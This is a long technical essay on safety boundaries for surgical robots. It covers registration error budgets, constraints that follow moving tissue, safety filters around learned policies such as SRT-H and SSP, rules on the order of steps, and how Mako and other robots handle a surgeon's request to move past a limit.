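A robot can therefore stay within its limit and still cut the wrong tissue. Suppose the registration places the planned cut 3 mm too far to the left. The saw stays inside the calculated cut, but the blade goes 3 mm into bone that the plan protects. The screen does not show the error, because the software draws the picture from the same registration. In a review of safety assurance for orthopaedic and neurosurgical robots, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) treat navigation and registration as the first layer to check, before planning and the robot's motion and force.

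### An error budget

An error budget estimates how far the calculated boundary may lie from the real one. The figures in this example are invented. Each is a standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error, in the direction that matters, straight across the boundary:

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 1.0 mm | 1.00 |
| Patient movement | 0.5 mm | 0.25 |
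| Tool calibration | 0.4 mm | 0.16 |
| Tracking | 0.3 mm | 0.09 |
| Combined | about 1.2 mm | 1.50 |

If the errors are independent, they sometimes cancel out, so their combined standard deviation is less than the sum of the individual ones. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, √1.5, or about 1.2 mm. A margin of two standard deviations is then about 2.4 mm. If the errors are normally distributed, about 2.3% of the time the real structure will extend past the boundary into the area where the tool is allowed to cut. The tool would cut it only if the surgeon also worked right up to the boundary at that spot.

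Suppose that diseased bone extends to within 2 mm of a nerve. With a margin of 2.4 mm, the robot stops before it reaches the last 0.4 mm of diseased bone. The surgeon could move the boundary to the edge of the diseased bone, but this reduces the margin to 2 mm, or about 1.6 standard deviations, and raises the risk from 2.3% to about 5%. Whether to accept that depends on how much the remaining diseased bone would harm the patient compared with losing the nerve.

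Better equipment can help, provided it reduces the right error:

| Improvement | Combined error | Margin of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 mm | 2.45 mm |
| Perfect tracking | 1.19 mm | 2.37 mm |
| Perfect tracking and tool calibration | 1.12 mm | 2.24 mm |
| Half the registration error | 0.87 mm | 1.73 mm |

Only the last of these lets the robot reach all of the diseased bone while keeping the full margin. Because the errors combine as squares, the largest one dominates, and a perfect tracking camera would reduce the total error by less than a tenth of a millimetre. The surgeon can also use a measurement that does not depend on the registration. A nerve monitor, for example, passes a small current through the instrument and detects the muscle twitch that occurs when the tip comes near the muscle's nerve.

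Several of the calculation's assumptions are optimistic. The budget leaves out errors in the outline on the scan. Including them, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, would raise the margin to about 2.6 mm. The budget also assumes that its four errors are independent. If they always went in the same direction, their standard deviations would add up to 2.2 mm, and the margin would be 4.4 mm.

The budget also treats lasting errors the same as temporary ones. A registration error remains until someone repeats the registration, so it shifts every cut in the same direction. Patient movement varies from moment to moment, and the longer the operation, the more likely it is to be unusually large at some point. The tool is therefore more likely to cross the real boundary at least once during the operation than at any single moment.

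Finally, the bell curve is centred on zero, so errors are as likely to push the tool away from the nerve as towards it. If somebody knocks the bone markers and shifts the calculated boundary 1 mm towards the nerve, only 1.4 mm of the margin is left, and the 2.3% rises to about 12%.

### Soft tissue

The example used bone because bone keeps its shape. Once the team has registered a thigh bone and attached markers to it, six numbers (three for position and three for orientation) describe where every part of it is. Imperial College London, whose Mechatronics in Medicine Laboratory pioneered these boundaries for orthopaedics with a robot called Acrobot, describes orthopaedic surgery as an "uncharacteristically rigid environment". In many other procedures, the tissue shifts and deforms throughout the operation.

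The liver and brain change shape during surgery, so six numbers for position and orientation are not enough to describe them. The liver moves with every breath and bends under an instrument. When a surgeon opens the skull, fluid drains away and the brain sags, so it no longer matches a scan from the day before. A designer could allow for this with either a fixed margin as wide as the largest expected movement or a boundary that moves with the tissue. A fixed margin of a centimetre or more may take up most of the surgeon's working space.

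Such moving boundaries are usually called *dynamic active constraints*. A safety filter can enforce them if it accounts for the tissue's speed, as in the earlier example of a vessel that moves with the heartbeat. *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (2018) derives the equations for combinations of points, lines and planes that may all be moving. Its simulated experiments used two six-jointed arms carrying mock-ups of instruments for surgery through the nose.

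To use such equations, the software has to know how the tissue is moving, but a blood vessel has no joint sensors to measure its motion. The same paper describes linking the method to tracking from endoscope images as ongoing research. For soft tissue, this tracking is probably the harder part of the problem.

### Boundaries that follow the tissue

Researchers at Imperial College London have worked on both halves using the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the surgical robot. An earlier project, *Motor channelling for safe and effective dynamic constraints in Minimally Invasive Surgery*, predicted the anatomy's movement in three directions and compensated for it, while constraints on the surgeon's hand controls guided the task. The project applied this to scanning a tissue surface and handling vessels in heart surgery, and included a user study. Prediction works better for heartbeat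 and breathing, which repeat, than for a cough.

Cui and Rodriguez y Baena (2023), in *Proof of Concept Implementation of Forbidden Region Dynamic Active Constraints*, measured the tissue instead. Their system works in a cycle:

1. A depth camera captures the tissue surface as a cloud of points, 10 times a second, with a resolution of 0.5 mm at a distance of half a metre.
2. Software fits a model from an earlier scan to the new points.
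3. It finds the shortest distance between the instrument and the fitted model.
4. If that distance is less than a set safety distance, the system generates a force that guides the instrument away from the tissue.

The fitting step is fast because it assumes that breathing changes the tissue by an affine transformation, in which the whole model may shift, turn, stretch or shear but straight lines stay straight. This is a reasonable first approximation for a breath, but it cannot represent a dent where an instrument presses or the two edges of a fresh cut, so the model is likely to fit worst near where the surgeon is working.

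The camera's speed limits accuracy as well. At 10 images a second, a vessel wall moving at 20 mm/s travels 2 mm between one image and the next, before the software has calculated anything. (The 20 mm/s is an invented figure.)

Cui and Rodriguez y Baena tested the system on a silicone model of an aorta, with a water pump to make it pulsate. The instrument followed a path of 500 points above the moving surface, and the safety distance was 8 mm. Instead of a human surgeon, a controller called the "virtual surgeon" received the corrective force and moved the instrument accordingly. When the surface rose to within 8 mm of the tip, the system guided the tip back out.

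The experiment's main result, an average distance, is weaker evidence of tissue safety than it appears because it was measured to target points on the path rather than to the tissue. Across 726 recorded positions, the tip was on average 13.28 mm from its target point. Because this exceeds 8 mm, Cui and Rodriguez y Baena take it as a sign that the system kept the tissue safe, but a tip 13 mm from its target point could still be touching the model aorta. An average would also hide brief violations, and the experiment included at least one, since the corrective force acts only after the instrument has entered the forbidden region.

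Cui's later doctoral thesis, *Forbidden region dynamic active constraints for tele-operative surgery* (2024), reports that the system maintained the predefined safety distance in every laboratory trial. In a pilot study with human operators, the system kept the instrument at a safe distance from the moving target more effectively than users did without the constraint. Testing with people is a meaningful step beyond the virtual surgeon, which followed every corrective force perfectly and at once. However, the pilot study used a laboratory model, without blood or smoke in front of the camera.

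A safety distance of 8 mm also limits what such a boundary can do. An instrument kept 8 mm from a vessel cannot operate on it. The boundary can protect a neighbouring structure if there is enough room, but in the earlier example, where the diseased tissue is 2 mm from a nerve, it would put the target well out of reach.

The thesis also addresses errors in the position of the instrument itself. The research robot moves its joints through cables, which stretch and slip slightly, so the tip is not quite where the joint sensors indicate. Cui developed a calibration that runs during use, because several of the causes change over time. In *Forbidden Region Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Tools Collision Avoidance*, Iacono, Siciliano and Ficuciello at the University of Naples addressed the same problem by combining joint readings with endoscope images. They used the corrected position to place a virtual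 cylinder around one instrument, at twice its width, to keep the other instrument from hitting it.

Six novice and six experienced surgeons tried this system. Each held one instrument at the centre of a circle 20 mm across and moved the other around three quarters of it, five times with the cylinder and five times without. For all six novices, the smallest gap between the instruments was significantly larger with the cylinder, by about 10%, while none of the experienced surgeons showed a significant change. However, Iacono and colleagues measured the gaps with the same tracking method that placed the cylinder. If the tracking were off by a millimetre, the cylinder and the measured gap would both be off by the same amount, and the test would not reveal the error. An independent measuring device would avoid this problem.

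### Taylor's argument for patient-specific models

Russell Taylor, a medical robotics researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argues in a 2026 commentary published alongside *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* that patient safety depends on boundaries of this kind. He says a team of people and robots needs shared awareness of the situation, clear communication of clinical intent, and patient-specific models that keep the robot's actions within protective boundaries. At a Johns Hopkins briefing, reported by Becker's ASC in *Surgery's future gold standard*, he compared the robot to power steering in a car because it follows the surgeon's hand.

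The argument is strong because it treats the three requirements as a set. The right boundary depends on what the surgeon is trying to do, which a robot cannot determine from a model of the anatomy. When surgeons remove a gallbladder, they protect the duct that drains it until they have identified that duct with certainty, and then they clip and cut it. The forbidden region changes at that point even though the anatomy has not. The main bile duct next to it stays forbidden throughout. A robot with an excellent anatomical model but no information about the stage of the operation would either block a necessary cut or permit a disastrous one.

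The argument works only if someone can build such a model, align it with the patient and update it as the surgeon changes the anatomy. Existing systems come reasonably close for bone, but the components for soft tissue are still research projects. The lead article lists software that predicts where dissection is safe or dangerous during gallbladder removal, and other software that predicts how the brain shifts during temporal lobe surgery. According to the article, surgical AI models are generally trained on too few cases, often only dozens, to work reliably on new patients. A predicted boundary may be wrong for patients with unusual anatomy, who need one most.

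Taylor's proposal also needs a way to convey uncertainty, because a surface on a screen looks the same whether the model is accurate to 0.5 mm or 5 mm. For the team to share awareness of the situation, either the display has to show the surgeon where the model is reliable, or the software has to widen the margin where it is unreliable.

### When the boundary stops being valid

A boundary can be correct at the start of an operation and wrong an hour later. The robot should treat its boundary as invalid as soon as it can no longer trust one of the measurements behind it. Some failures are easy to detect, and others leave hardly any trace:

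| Event | Possible sign | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant blocks the tracking camera | No marker positions arrive | Movement of the patient during the gap |
| Somebody knocks the markers on the bone | A landmark no longer matches its stored position | A small shift, or one that happens after the check |
| The table or the robot's base moves | The patient's position changes relative to the robot | Movement of any part that carries no marker |
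| Soft tissue changes shape | The camera's surface no longer fits the model | Changes beneath the visible surface |
| The instrument's cables stretch | Joint readings and camera images disagree | An error that affects both measurements |

The markers usually sit on a rigid frame. If a knock bends the frame, the camera can detect it because the distances between markers have changed. If the knock turns the whole frame on its pin, those distances stay the same, so the software treats the turn as movement of the bone and moves the boundary with it. Touching a landmark on the bone can reveal the error, but one landmark is not enough because the frame may have rotated about an axis that passes near it. Three landmarks that do not lie in a line are safer.

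The check also needs a threshold. If the team accepts any mismatch below 1 mm, a shift of nearly 1 mm may go undetected, which in the invented budget was enough to raise the 2.3% to about 12%. A threshold of 0.2 mm would reject many good registrations because the probe is not that precise. The designer should therefore add to the margin the largest shift that the check can miss.

When the camera loses its view, the last known position of the tissue stays useful for a short time. If the tissue can move at up to 5 mm/s and the margin has 1 mm to spare, the old boundary is valid for at most 0.2 seconds, or two missed images on a camera that takes 10 a second. The tool must also stop within this time. If the robot waits a second before reacting, the tissue could move 5 mm.

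When a boundary is invalid, the reasonable response for a bone saw is to stop the blade, alert the surgeon to the reason, and keep the blade off until the team has restored the view or registered again. A console robot could switch off cutting and heat but still allow slow withdrawal under the surgeon's control. The boundary should not just disappear, because the surgeon may be relying on it and may not notice that it has gone. Nor should the robot keep enforcing it, because a wall in the wrong place could trap an instrument that the surgeon needs to withdraw.

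Registering again corrects the boundary only for later cuts. If a landmark check fails, the markers may have moved at any time since the last successful check, so the team also has to inspect every cut made since then. With a check every five minutes, that might mean inspecting one surface of the bone, but if the only earlier check was at the start, it means inspecting every cut made so far.

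## Can fixed limits contain a robot driven by a learned policy?

When a robot mills bone from an approved plan, its complete path is set before the tool moves. The surgeon can look at the path on a screen, and software can check every point of it against the boundary. A learned policy is a control program that developers train on data, such as recorded operations, to turn sensor data into movements. It typically computes only the next moment of movement from the latest measurements or camera images, so the surgeon can approve the task and the envelope in advance but not the path. Software therefore has to check each action against the envelope as the policy produces it.

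Engineers also can't read a learned policy the way they read a planner's rules. *SSP* points out that training data cannot cover every variation, so a policy may behave unpredictably in new situations. A position limit is attractive here because a safety filter can enforce it even if engineers don't understand the policy.

### STAR: a person approves the stitches

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) is a useful comparison because it sews soft tissue by itself but still works from a plan. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, used it to join two ends of small bowel inside live pigs. A neural network tracks the animal's breathing, but a conventional planner decides where the stitches go:

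1. A surgeon cuts the bowel, suspends the two open ends inside the abdomen and puts fluorescent markers on the corners.
2. When the operator asks for a plan, the robot waits for a pause in the breathing, scans the tissue and proposes stitches 3 mm apart, with or without extra ones at the corners.
3. The operator selects a plan.
4. The robot places one stitch while the tissue is still, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
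5. It images the markers again. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, it asks the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise it suggests carrying on with the old one.

The 3 mm threshold comes from the size of the tool. A larger shift is more than half the width of the jaw that closes around the tissue, so the old plan would misplace the stitches.

For the live animals, the team offered fewer plan options and added human checks. The operator adjusted the robot's position before the first stitch and approved every firing of the needle.

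Across four pigs, the robot placed 86 stitches, and 29 of them (34%) needed manual adjustment. The average correction was 3.85 mm and the largest was 8.15 mm. On artificial bowel, the robot had needed 20 corrections in 118 stitches (17%). Saeidi and colleagues attribute the difference to conditions absent from the artificial bowel tests, such as swollen tissue that did not fit in the jaw and a tool that bent against its entry port. Bench tests probably overestimate the success rate of most robots of this kind.

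A surgeon working by hand on a fifth pig also had to make corrections, repositioning the needle nine times in 21 stitches. The robot took 62 minutes on average, compared with 26 for the surgeon. A week later the team tested the joins under pressure, stopping at 1.2 pounds per square inch to preserve the tissue. The surgeon's join and two of the robot's reached that limit, but the robot's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12. With only one hand-sewn pig for comparison, these results are weak evidence that the robot could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins.

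STAR also lacked two measurements that its envelope would have needed. Its force sensor sits where the tool attaches to the arm, so its readings combine the force at the tip with the tool's weight, the push of the entry port and the pull of the thread. The software cannot calculate how hard the tip is pressing because it has six readings for at least seven unknown forces and torques, so the robot could not enforce a force limit at the tissue. It also could not detect whether both layers of bowel were in the jaw before the needle fired, so the operator had to look.

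### SRT-H: a policy chooses the movements

The system in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not use an approved plan. It controls a da Vinci robot and performs one part of a gallbladder removal, the 17 steps of clipping and cutting the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder.

SRT-H consists of two neural networks, one above the other. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes the cycle. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five most recent images from the endoscope and produces three outputs:

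- an instruction for the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a flag that marks whether the robot needs to correct something
- a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right

The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is on and the next step otherwise. It uses that instruction and images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists to generate about two seconds of movement.

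The team trained both networks on about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. In some recordings, according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the operator deliberately put the robot into a bad position, for example by missing a grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. Without such recordings, a policy that copies people would be trained mostly on operations that went well and would have few examples of how to recover from a slip.

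The team then tested the system on eight gallbladders that it had not trained on. It completed all 17 steps on every one without anyone correcting its movements, though it paused for people to load clips and swap the clip applier for the cutter. They could also have steered it by voice. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* gives "grab the gallbladder head" as an example of a spoken command and "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example of a correction, which the system can learn from.

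All eight runs succeeded, but the component scores were lower. The high-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time, set the correction flag properly 95% of the time and picked the right correction 70% of the time. If each of the 17 steps had depended on a single instruction, and one wrong instruction had ruined the operation, 97% accuracy would have produced a complete run only about 60% of the time (0.97¹⁷). Wrong instructions must therefore often have been harmless or short-lived. The policy issues a new instruction every three seconds, and the robot can retry a missed grasp.

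Eight successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate of 31%. A robot that failed that often would still complete eight gallbladders in a row about one time in 20. The specimens also did not breathe or bleed. The policy still performed well when the team coloured one specimen with red dye to imitate blood, which the training data had not included, but dye doesn't keep flowing and cover the duct as bleeding can.

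In a later experiment, described in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot had the less dangerous job of holding the camera while a surgeon removed kidneys from live pigs in the usual way. The robot adjusted the view by itself, using only the endoscope's video. Although the pigs were breathing and bleeding, the surgeon made every cut, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a policy like SRT-H could safely use scissors.

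### A safety filter around a learned policy

SRT-H learned to recover from errors, which makes errors less likely to matter but doesn't firmly limit where the tool can go. *SSP* (Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy) adds two such limits and enforces them with a barrier-function filter between the policy and the robot.

The spatial constraint keeps the tip out of a forbidden sphere or cylinder. For a sphere with centre *c* and radius *r*, the barrier function for a tip at position *x* is

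*h*(*x*) = |*x* − *c*|² − *r*²

which is positive outside the sphere. The behavioural constraint keeps the robot near situations that appear in its training data. If *s* is the tool's current position and orientation and *s*ₙ is the closest one in the recorded demonstrations, then

*h*(*s*) = *d*² − |*s* − *s*ₙ|²

The robot must stay within a distance *d* of the nearest demonstration. The experiments set *d* to 0.5 without giving a unit, although the distance combines positions and angles. If the positions are in metres, like the lengths of the test paths, the tool could be half a metre from anything in the training data. The straight test path was only 0.35 m long, so the constraint may have been very loose.

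A filter also has to predict how the robot will respond to a command. *SSP* learns this from demonstrations with a neural network that outputs rates of change, and then records how wrong the network is. One figure, *E*, is the largest difference between predicted and actual velocity. Another is the largest error in predicted position. The filter assumes the worst case of both. For a flat wall, the result is

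maximum approach speed = *γ* × (distance − position error) − *E*

In the earlier example, with *γ* at 4 per second and the tool 5 mm from the wall, the cap was 20 mm/s. With an invented position error of 0.5 mm and an *E* of 3 mm/s, the cap drops to 4 × 4.5 − 3 = 15 mm/s, so the robot must approach more slowly when the model is less accurate.

The team tested the filter in a simulator on four tasks, using a conventional path follower and two kinds of learned policy as controllers. One kind was trained by imitation learning, which copies demonstrations. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, and was also guided by demonstrations. The results below are for the learned policies with a forbidden cylinder in the way. "Safe success" means the robot finished the task without touching the cylinder.

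| Task and training method | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Safe success without filter | Safe success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a needle, reinforcement | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Reach a needle, imitation | 58% | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Retrieve gauze, reinforcement | 72% | 0% | 12% | 68% |
| Retrieve gauze, imitation | 75% | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Pick up a needle, reinforcement | 98% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
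| Pick up a needle, imitation | 100% | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| Move a block, reinforcement | 57% | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Move a block, imitation | 100% | 10% | 0% | 65% |

Across all tasks, controllers and shapes, the filter reduced collisions from between 47% and 100% of runs to between 0% and 18%. The filtered figures are more informative than the unfiltered ones, which are high partly because the team placed an obstacle in the robot's way and the unfiltered controllers did nothing to avoid it. The unfiltered figures are therefore not an estimate of how often such a policy would hit an organ.

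With the filter, task success fell much more in some cases than in others. The reinforcement policy picked up the needle in 94% of runs with no forbidden zone, and did so safely in 74% with zones and the filter, averaged over both shapes. For moving a block, the figure fell from 73% to 60%, and the other two tasks hardly changed. The imitation policy fared much worse with the needle. Unfiltered, it picked up the needle in 99% of runs if collisions are ignored. With the filter and the cylinder, it succeeded safely in 12% of runs and collided in 5%, so in the remaining 83% it neither touched the cylinder nor finished. The filter probably pushed the tool off the path the policy had learned, and the policy could not continue the task from there. In an operation, unlike in a simulator, a stalled robot could harm the patient, for example if it is holding a needle halfway through tissue.

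One of the paper's comparisons can't be right as printed. The filtered path follower is reported to have picked up the needle without a collision in 88% of runs, but to have picked it up with or without a collision in only 78%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it includes the collision-free runs. The runs without any forbidden zone are therefore a better baseline for measuring how much the filter reduces success.

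The team also tested the reinforcement-learning policy on the da Vinci Research Kit, with a virtual sphere of 40 mm radius or a somewhat smaller cylinder between the tool and its target. The tool entered the forbidden zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. This is encouraging, but a filter that failed in a quarter of trials would still get through ten without a failure about one time in 18. The zones were also large, simple and stationary, with room to go around them, whereas a surgeon working near a bile duct often has only a few millimetres of room.

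### Keeping the instrument in view

A person supervising a robot has to see what it is doing, so the envelope should include visibility as a system condition. *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that moves the camera to keep the instrument in view. It plans ten steps ahead and replans every cycle. A learned model corrects its predictions, but the movements come from this planning, not from a learned policy.

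The constraint keeps the instrument inside a circle in the camera image, with centre *c* and radius *r*. If *s* is the instrument's position in the image, the barrier function is *h* = *r*² − |*s* − *c*|². On the real robot, *h* could fall by at most half per step, so the camera has to react before the instrument reaches the edge.

The uncertainty model uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts a value and estimates how far off the prediction may be. It is trained to predict the difference between where the instrument should appear in the image and where it does appear, which friction and bending in the arm can cause. The controller corrects for the predicted error and shrinks the circle's radius in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. If the radius is 300 pixels, the uncertainty is 15 pixels and the radius shrinks by twice the uncertainty, the instrument must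 stay within 270 pixels of the centre.

In simulation, with a 10% error in the description of the arm's geometry and added noise, the results were as follows:

| Controller | Time with the instrument in view |
|---|---|
| No visibility constraint | 61.73% |
| Visibility constraint | 98.97% |
| Visibility constraint and uncertainty model | 99.98% |

Most of the gain comes from the constraint, but the baseline was weak because the unconstrained camera stayed still while the instrument moved away. The uncertainty model also cut the tracking error by about three quarters.

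The harder comparison used Toumai, a commercial surgical robot, with three small spheres sewn to a surgical drape in place of lymph nodes. A controller that constantly centred the instrument kept it in view 100% of the time on the first stretch, compared with 99.98% for the new controller. But the constant centring made the image jitter and moved the arm about 20 times as much, by a measure based on the energy of its motion. Wang and colleagues accept very slightly less visibility in exchange for a much steadier picture, which most surgeons would probably prefer.

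Visibility was 99.92% over the whole sequence of three targets. The robot visited all three, but the experiment reports no success rate over repeated trials, so any reduction in task success is unknown. In a ten-minute task, 99.92% visibility would leave about half a second without a view. That hardly matters while the instrument moves between targets, but it could matter a great deal during a cut.

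### What the guarantees assume

*SSP* includes a proof that a robot which starts in a safe state stays safe under its filter, provided the real error never exceeds *E*. Subtracting *E* then covers the worst case, so the usual barrier-function argument applies.

The weak point is the condition on *E*. *E* is the largest error the team measured while the robot was running, and a later run could produce a larger one. The behavioural constraint is meant to address this by keeping the robot where its learned model is accurate, but the filter uses the same model to enforce the constraint. If the model is wrong enough, the robot can drift out of the region where the model is accurate.

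Nine of the 24 simulated combinations of task, shape and controller had collisions, which would not have happened if all the assumptions had held. Poor predictions may explain part of this. When the path follower reached for the needle, its prediction errors were about 100 times those of the imitation policy, and it hit the cylinder in 17% of runs. But the imitation policy still hit it in 12%, so something else was probably wrong too. Other possible causes are that the simulator moves in discrete steps, that at some moments no command may have satisfied both constraints, and that the filter approximates the edge of the cylinder with a smoothed formula. Six of the nine combinations with collisions involved the cylinder.

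The camera controller promises less. Its guarantee is probabilistic, meaning that the instrument stays in view with a probability that the designer chooses. At 99%, the instrument could be out of view 1% of the time without breaking the promise. Even this depends on assumptions:

| Assumption about | *SSP* | Camera controller |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The software knows where the forbidden zone is, and its error in the tool's position stays within the recorded maximum | The software can find the instrument in the image and knows its distance from the camera |
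| Dynamics | No future prediction error exceeds the largest recorded one, and a permitted command always exists | Errors follow a bell curve, and recent movements are a good guide to the next one |
| Tissue | The structure to protect is a stationary sphere or cylinder, and only the tip can harm it | Nothing such as blood or smoke hides an instrument that is inside the circle |

The assumptions about tissue are the least realistic for an operating room. *SSP* leaves detecting forbidden zones from camera images to future work, so in the experiments somebody had to enter the zones by hand. The proof covers only the sphere in the robot's coordinates, so it does not account for registration errors.

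### Errors inside the permitted region

Even if these assumptions held, a position limit would miss some of the worst errors. In a video on the project page for *SRT-H*, the robot mistakenly aims the clip applier at both tubes at once, until the high-level policy corrects it. No boundary around the surgical site would have stopped this, because the robot has to clip each tube in turn, and any region that allows this also lets it reach the wrong tube.

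A designer could shrink the region for each step, so that the robot can reach only the left tube while clipping it. This helps if the software identifies the right tube but moves the instrument wrongly. If the software has mistaken the main bile duct for the duct it should clip, the smaller region will be around the main bile duct, and the filter will guide the clip applier to it. A second program that identifies the tubes could catch the mistake, but two networks trained on the same images may well make the same one.

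Several other errors also pass a check on position:

| Error | Why the position limit allows it | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cuts a tube before clipping it | The scissors are in the right place at the wrong time | A rule about the order of steps |
| A stitch goes through only one layer of bowel | The needle follows its permitted path | A sensor in the jaw, or a person looking |
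| The gripper tears tissue | A small permitted movement can produce a large force | A force measurement at the tip |
| The robot carries on while a vessel bleeds | The harm comes from what it fails to do | A bleeding detector, or a person watching |

### Limits on the order of steps

Surgeons already follow rules about the order of steps. *Early learning curve changes in objective performance indicators during robotic cholecystectomy* describes 33 gallbladder removals by one surgeon and divides each into as many as seven steps. The surgeon clipped and cut the duct and the artery only after obtaining the critical view, which means clearing away enough tissue to see that just two structures lead into the gallbladder.

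A robot could enforce such a rule as a hard limit, for example by keeping the cutter disabled until somebody had confirmed the critical view and the robot had registered a clip on each side of the planned cut. A list of permitted steps is short enough for engineers to check completely, which they cannot do with the policy itself.

SRT-H's two layers would make a check on the order of steps fairly easy to add. Its high-level policy learned the order from demonstrations and gets the next step wrong 3% of the time. With one instruction every three seconds, that is about one wrong instruction every 100 seconds. The instructions are words from a limited set, so a simple program between the layers could block any that came out of order. It would not catch a correct instruction that the low-level policy carried out badly, which may be what happened when the robot reached for both tubes with the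 clip applier.

A rule against cutting the duct before it is clipped also depends on how clipping is measured. Counting how often the clip applier has fired is easy, but a clip can miss the duct. If the rule relies on that count, the robot may obey the rule and still cut an open duct.

The tool change is already a crude version of such a limit. SRT-H can't cut until a person replaces the clip applier with the cutter. In the experiments this pause was a practical necessity, but a hospital could require the surgeon to inspect the clips before anyone fits the cutter.

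### When the robot should stop and ask

A limit on uncertainty stops the robot when it has too little basis for its next action. STAR's 3 mm rule is one of the simplest, since it compares two images and needs no estimate of confidence. The behavioural constraint in *SSP* is also a limit on uncertainty, because it treats distance from the training data as a warning sign. However, it measures that distance only by the tool's position and orientation. If a patient's duct runs in an unusual place, the tool can be in a familiar position above anatomy that is absent from the training data. A useful limit for surgery would also have to compare the images with the training data.

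Any threshold will also stop the robot when nothing is wrong. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous choice in ten of every 1,000 steps, and a detector catches nine of them but also stops 5% of the correct steps. It will stop the robot about 59 times, and around 50 of these stops, or roughly six in seven, will be false alarms where the right response is to carry on. In an operation of 17 steps, that is about one stop per patient. An operator who is so often asked about safe steps may stop checking carefully, which limits how much protection asking provides.

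Asking the operator makes most sense before an action the robot cannot undo, such as cutting a duct, rather than one it can repeat, such as a missed grasp. In the live pigs, STAR asked before every firing of the needle, and supervision took about ten of the 62 minutes. SRT-H's correction flag starts another attempt without calling anyone. A designer could require the robot to ask after two or three failed corrections, and before every clip and every cut.

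The robot also has to be able to wait safely for the answer. STAR can wait for another breath before it fires the needle. But if a clip is loose when a robot cuts a vessel, the patient loses blood while the robot waits, so the question about the clips has to come before the cut.

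## What should happen when a surgeon asks for a movement past a limit?

STAR prompts its operator before every firing of the needle, but at a hard limit the surgeon has to make the request, because the robot has blocked a movement the surgeon wants. Manufacturers have already built several ways of handling such requests into their machines.

### What existing robots allow

Mako, a robotic arm for hip and knee replacement from the US company Stryker, works much like the knee saw in the earlier examples. Stryker's *Mako TKA Surgical Guide* (2016) covers the first version of Mako's software for total knee replacement. In Cutting Mode, the saw has power and the arm keeps it within the planned boundary. Free Mode lets the surgeon move the arm anywhere, but it cuts power to the saw before lifting the boundary. The surgeon therefore cannot run the saw outside the boundary while it is on the arm.

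A surgeon who wants a different cut has to change the plan. Stryker says in a brochure that the surgeon can modify the plan on screen during the operation, for instance to balance the ligaments. The revised plan then sets a new boundary.

A surgeon can also cut with no boundary at all. Stryker's *Mako System User Guide* describes an Override button, under a cover on the control panel, for use if the arm fails. Someone presses the emergency stop, which locks the arm, then lifts the cover and presses the button. The surgeon can then use the saw freehand with a foot pedal. As the guide describes it, the button works only after an emergency stop but doesn't require the arm to have failed, so a surgeon could in principle use it to get past an unwelcome boundary. Doing so would take several deliberate actions, and pushing on the handle would not be enough.

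Handheld tools usually limit the cutting and leave the surgeon's hand free to move. According to *A novel handheld robotic-assisted system for unicompartmental knee arthroplasty*, the NAVIO handpiece for partial knee replacement can pull its burr back into a guard when the burr leaves the planned zone, or slow the burr and stop it at the edge. With a newer Stryker handpiece, the surgeon touches a point on the shin bone during registration, and the software generates a plane from it. Stryker's *Mako RPS* says the saw stops cutting if it crosses that plane. The surgeon sets this limit shortly before cutting up to it, so it protects against a slip of the hand but not against a badly chosen point.

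The TSolution One, which mills bone by itself, gives the surgeon less to adjust. *THINK surgical TSolution-One (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes its use at a hospital in Singapore. A manual override button kept the cutter under the surgeon's control, but the surgeon could not change the plan during the operation. The mill could not distinguish between tissues, so the surgeon had to hold soft tissue out of its path or stop the mill. If the software calculated that the knee was outside the mill's working range, a company employee in the room tried to correct the error. If that failed, the surgeon finished with conventional instruments instead. According to *Advanced surgical tool*, a built-in program can also suspend the operation and sound an alarm.

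Some active robots now let the surgeon revise the plan during the operation. The one in *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* mills the bone to either the original plan or the revised one.

The AquaBeam also works from an approved plan, the treatment map. A surgeon who wants to remove tissue outside the map would have to change the map or use another instrument.

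On a da Vinci console, the surgeon steers every movement, normally without a planned cut to stay within. Near a blood vessel, the main protection is the surgeon's judgement. The arms still have physical limits, such as the end of a joint's travel, but no permission can extend those, so the team has to reposition the arm. Another console robot, Senhance, uses soft limits on force. *Senhance Robotic Platform in Pediatrics* describes alerts that the surgeon receives when pressure or tension reaches a preset threshold.

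### Four kinds of request

A surgeon pushing against a limit produces the same signal whatever the reason, but the right response depends on what is wrong. The requests can be sorted like this:

| What is wrong | Response |
|---|---|
| The plan does not suit the patient, and the new movement is within the range the manufacturer has validated | Revise the plan and approve it again |
| The movement is outside the validated range | Refuse it, and let the surgeon continue by hand |
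| The boundary may be in the wrong place | Stop cutting and register again |
| The patient is in immediate danger | Make stopping, release and withdrawal available at once |

Revising the plan should be routine, because plans are often slightly wrong. In Stryker's guide, the default cut through the shin bone of a bow-legged patient removes 7 mm of bone on the less worn side, and the recommended range is 5 to 9 mm. If the surgeon finds the cut 2 mm too shallow, a revised plan to remove 9 mm is still within that range.

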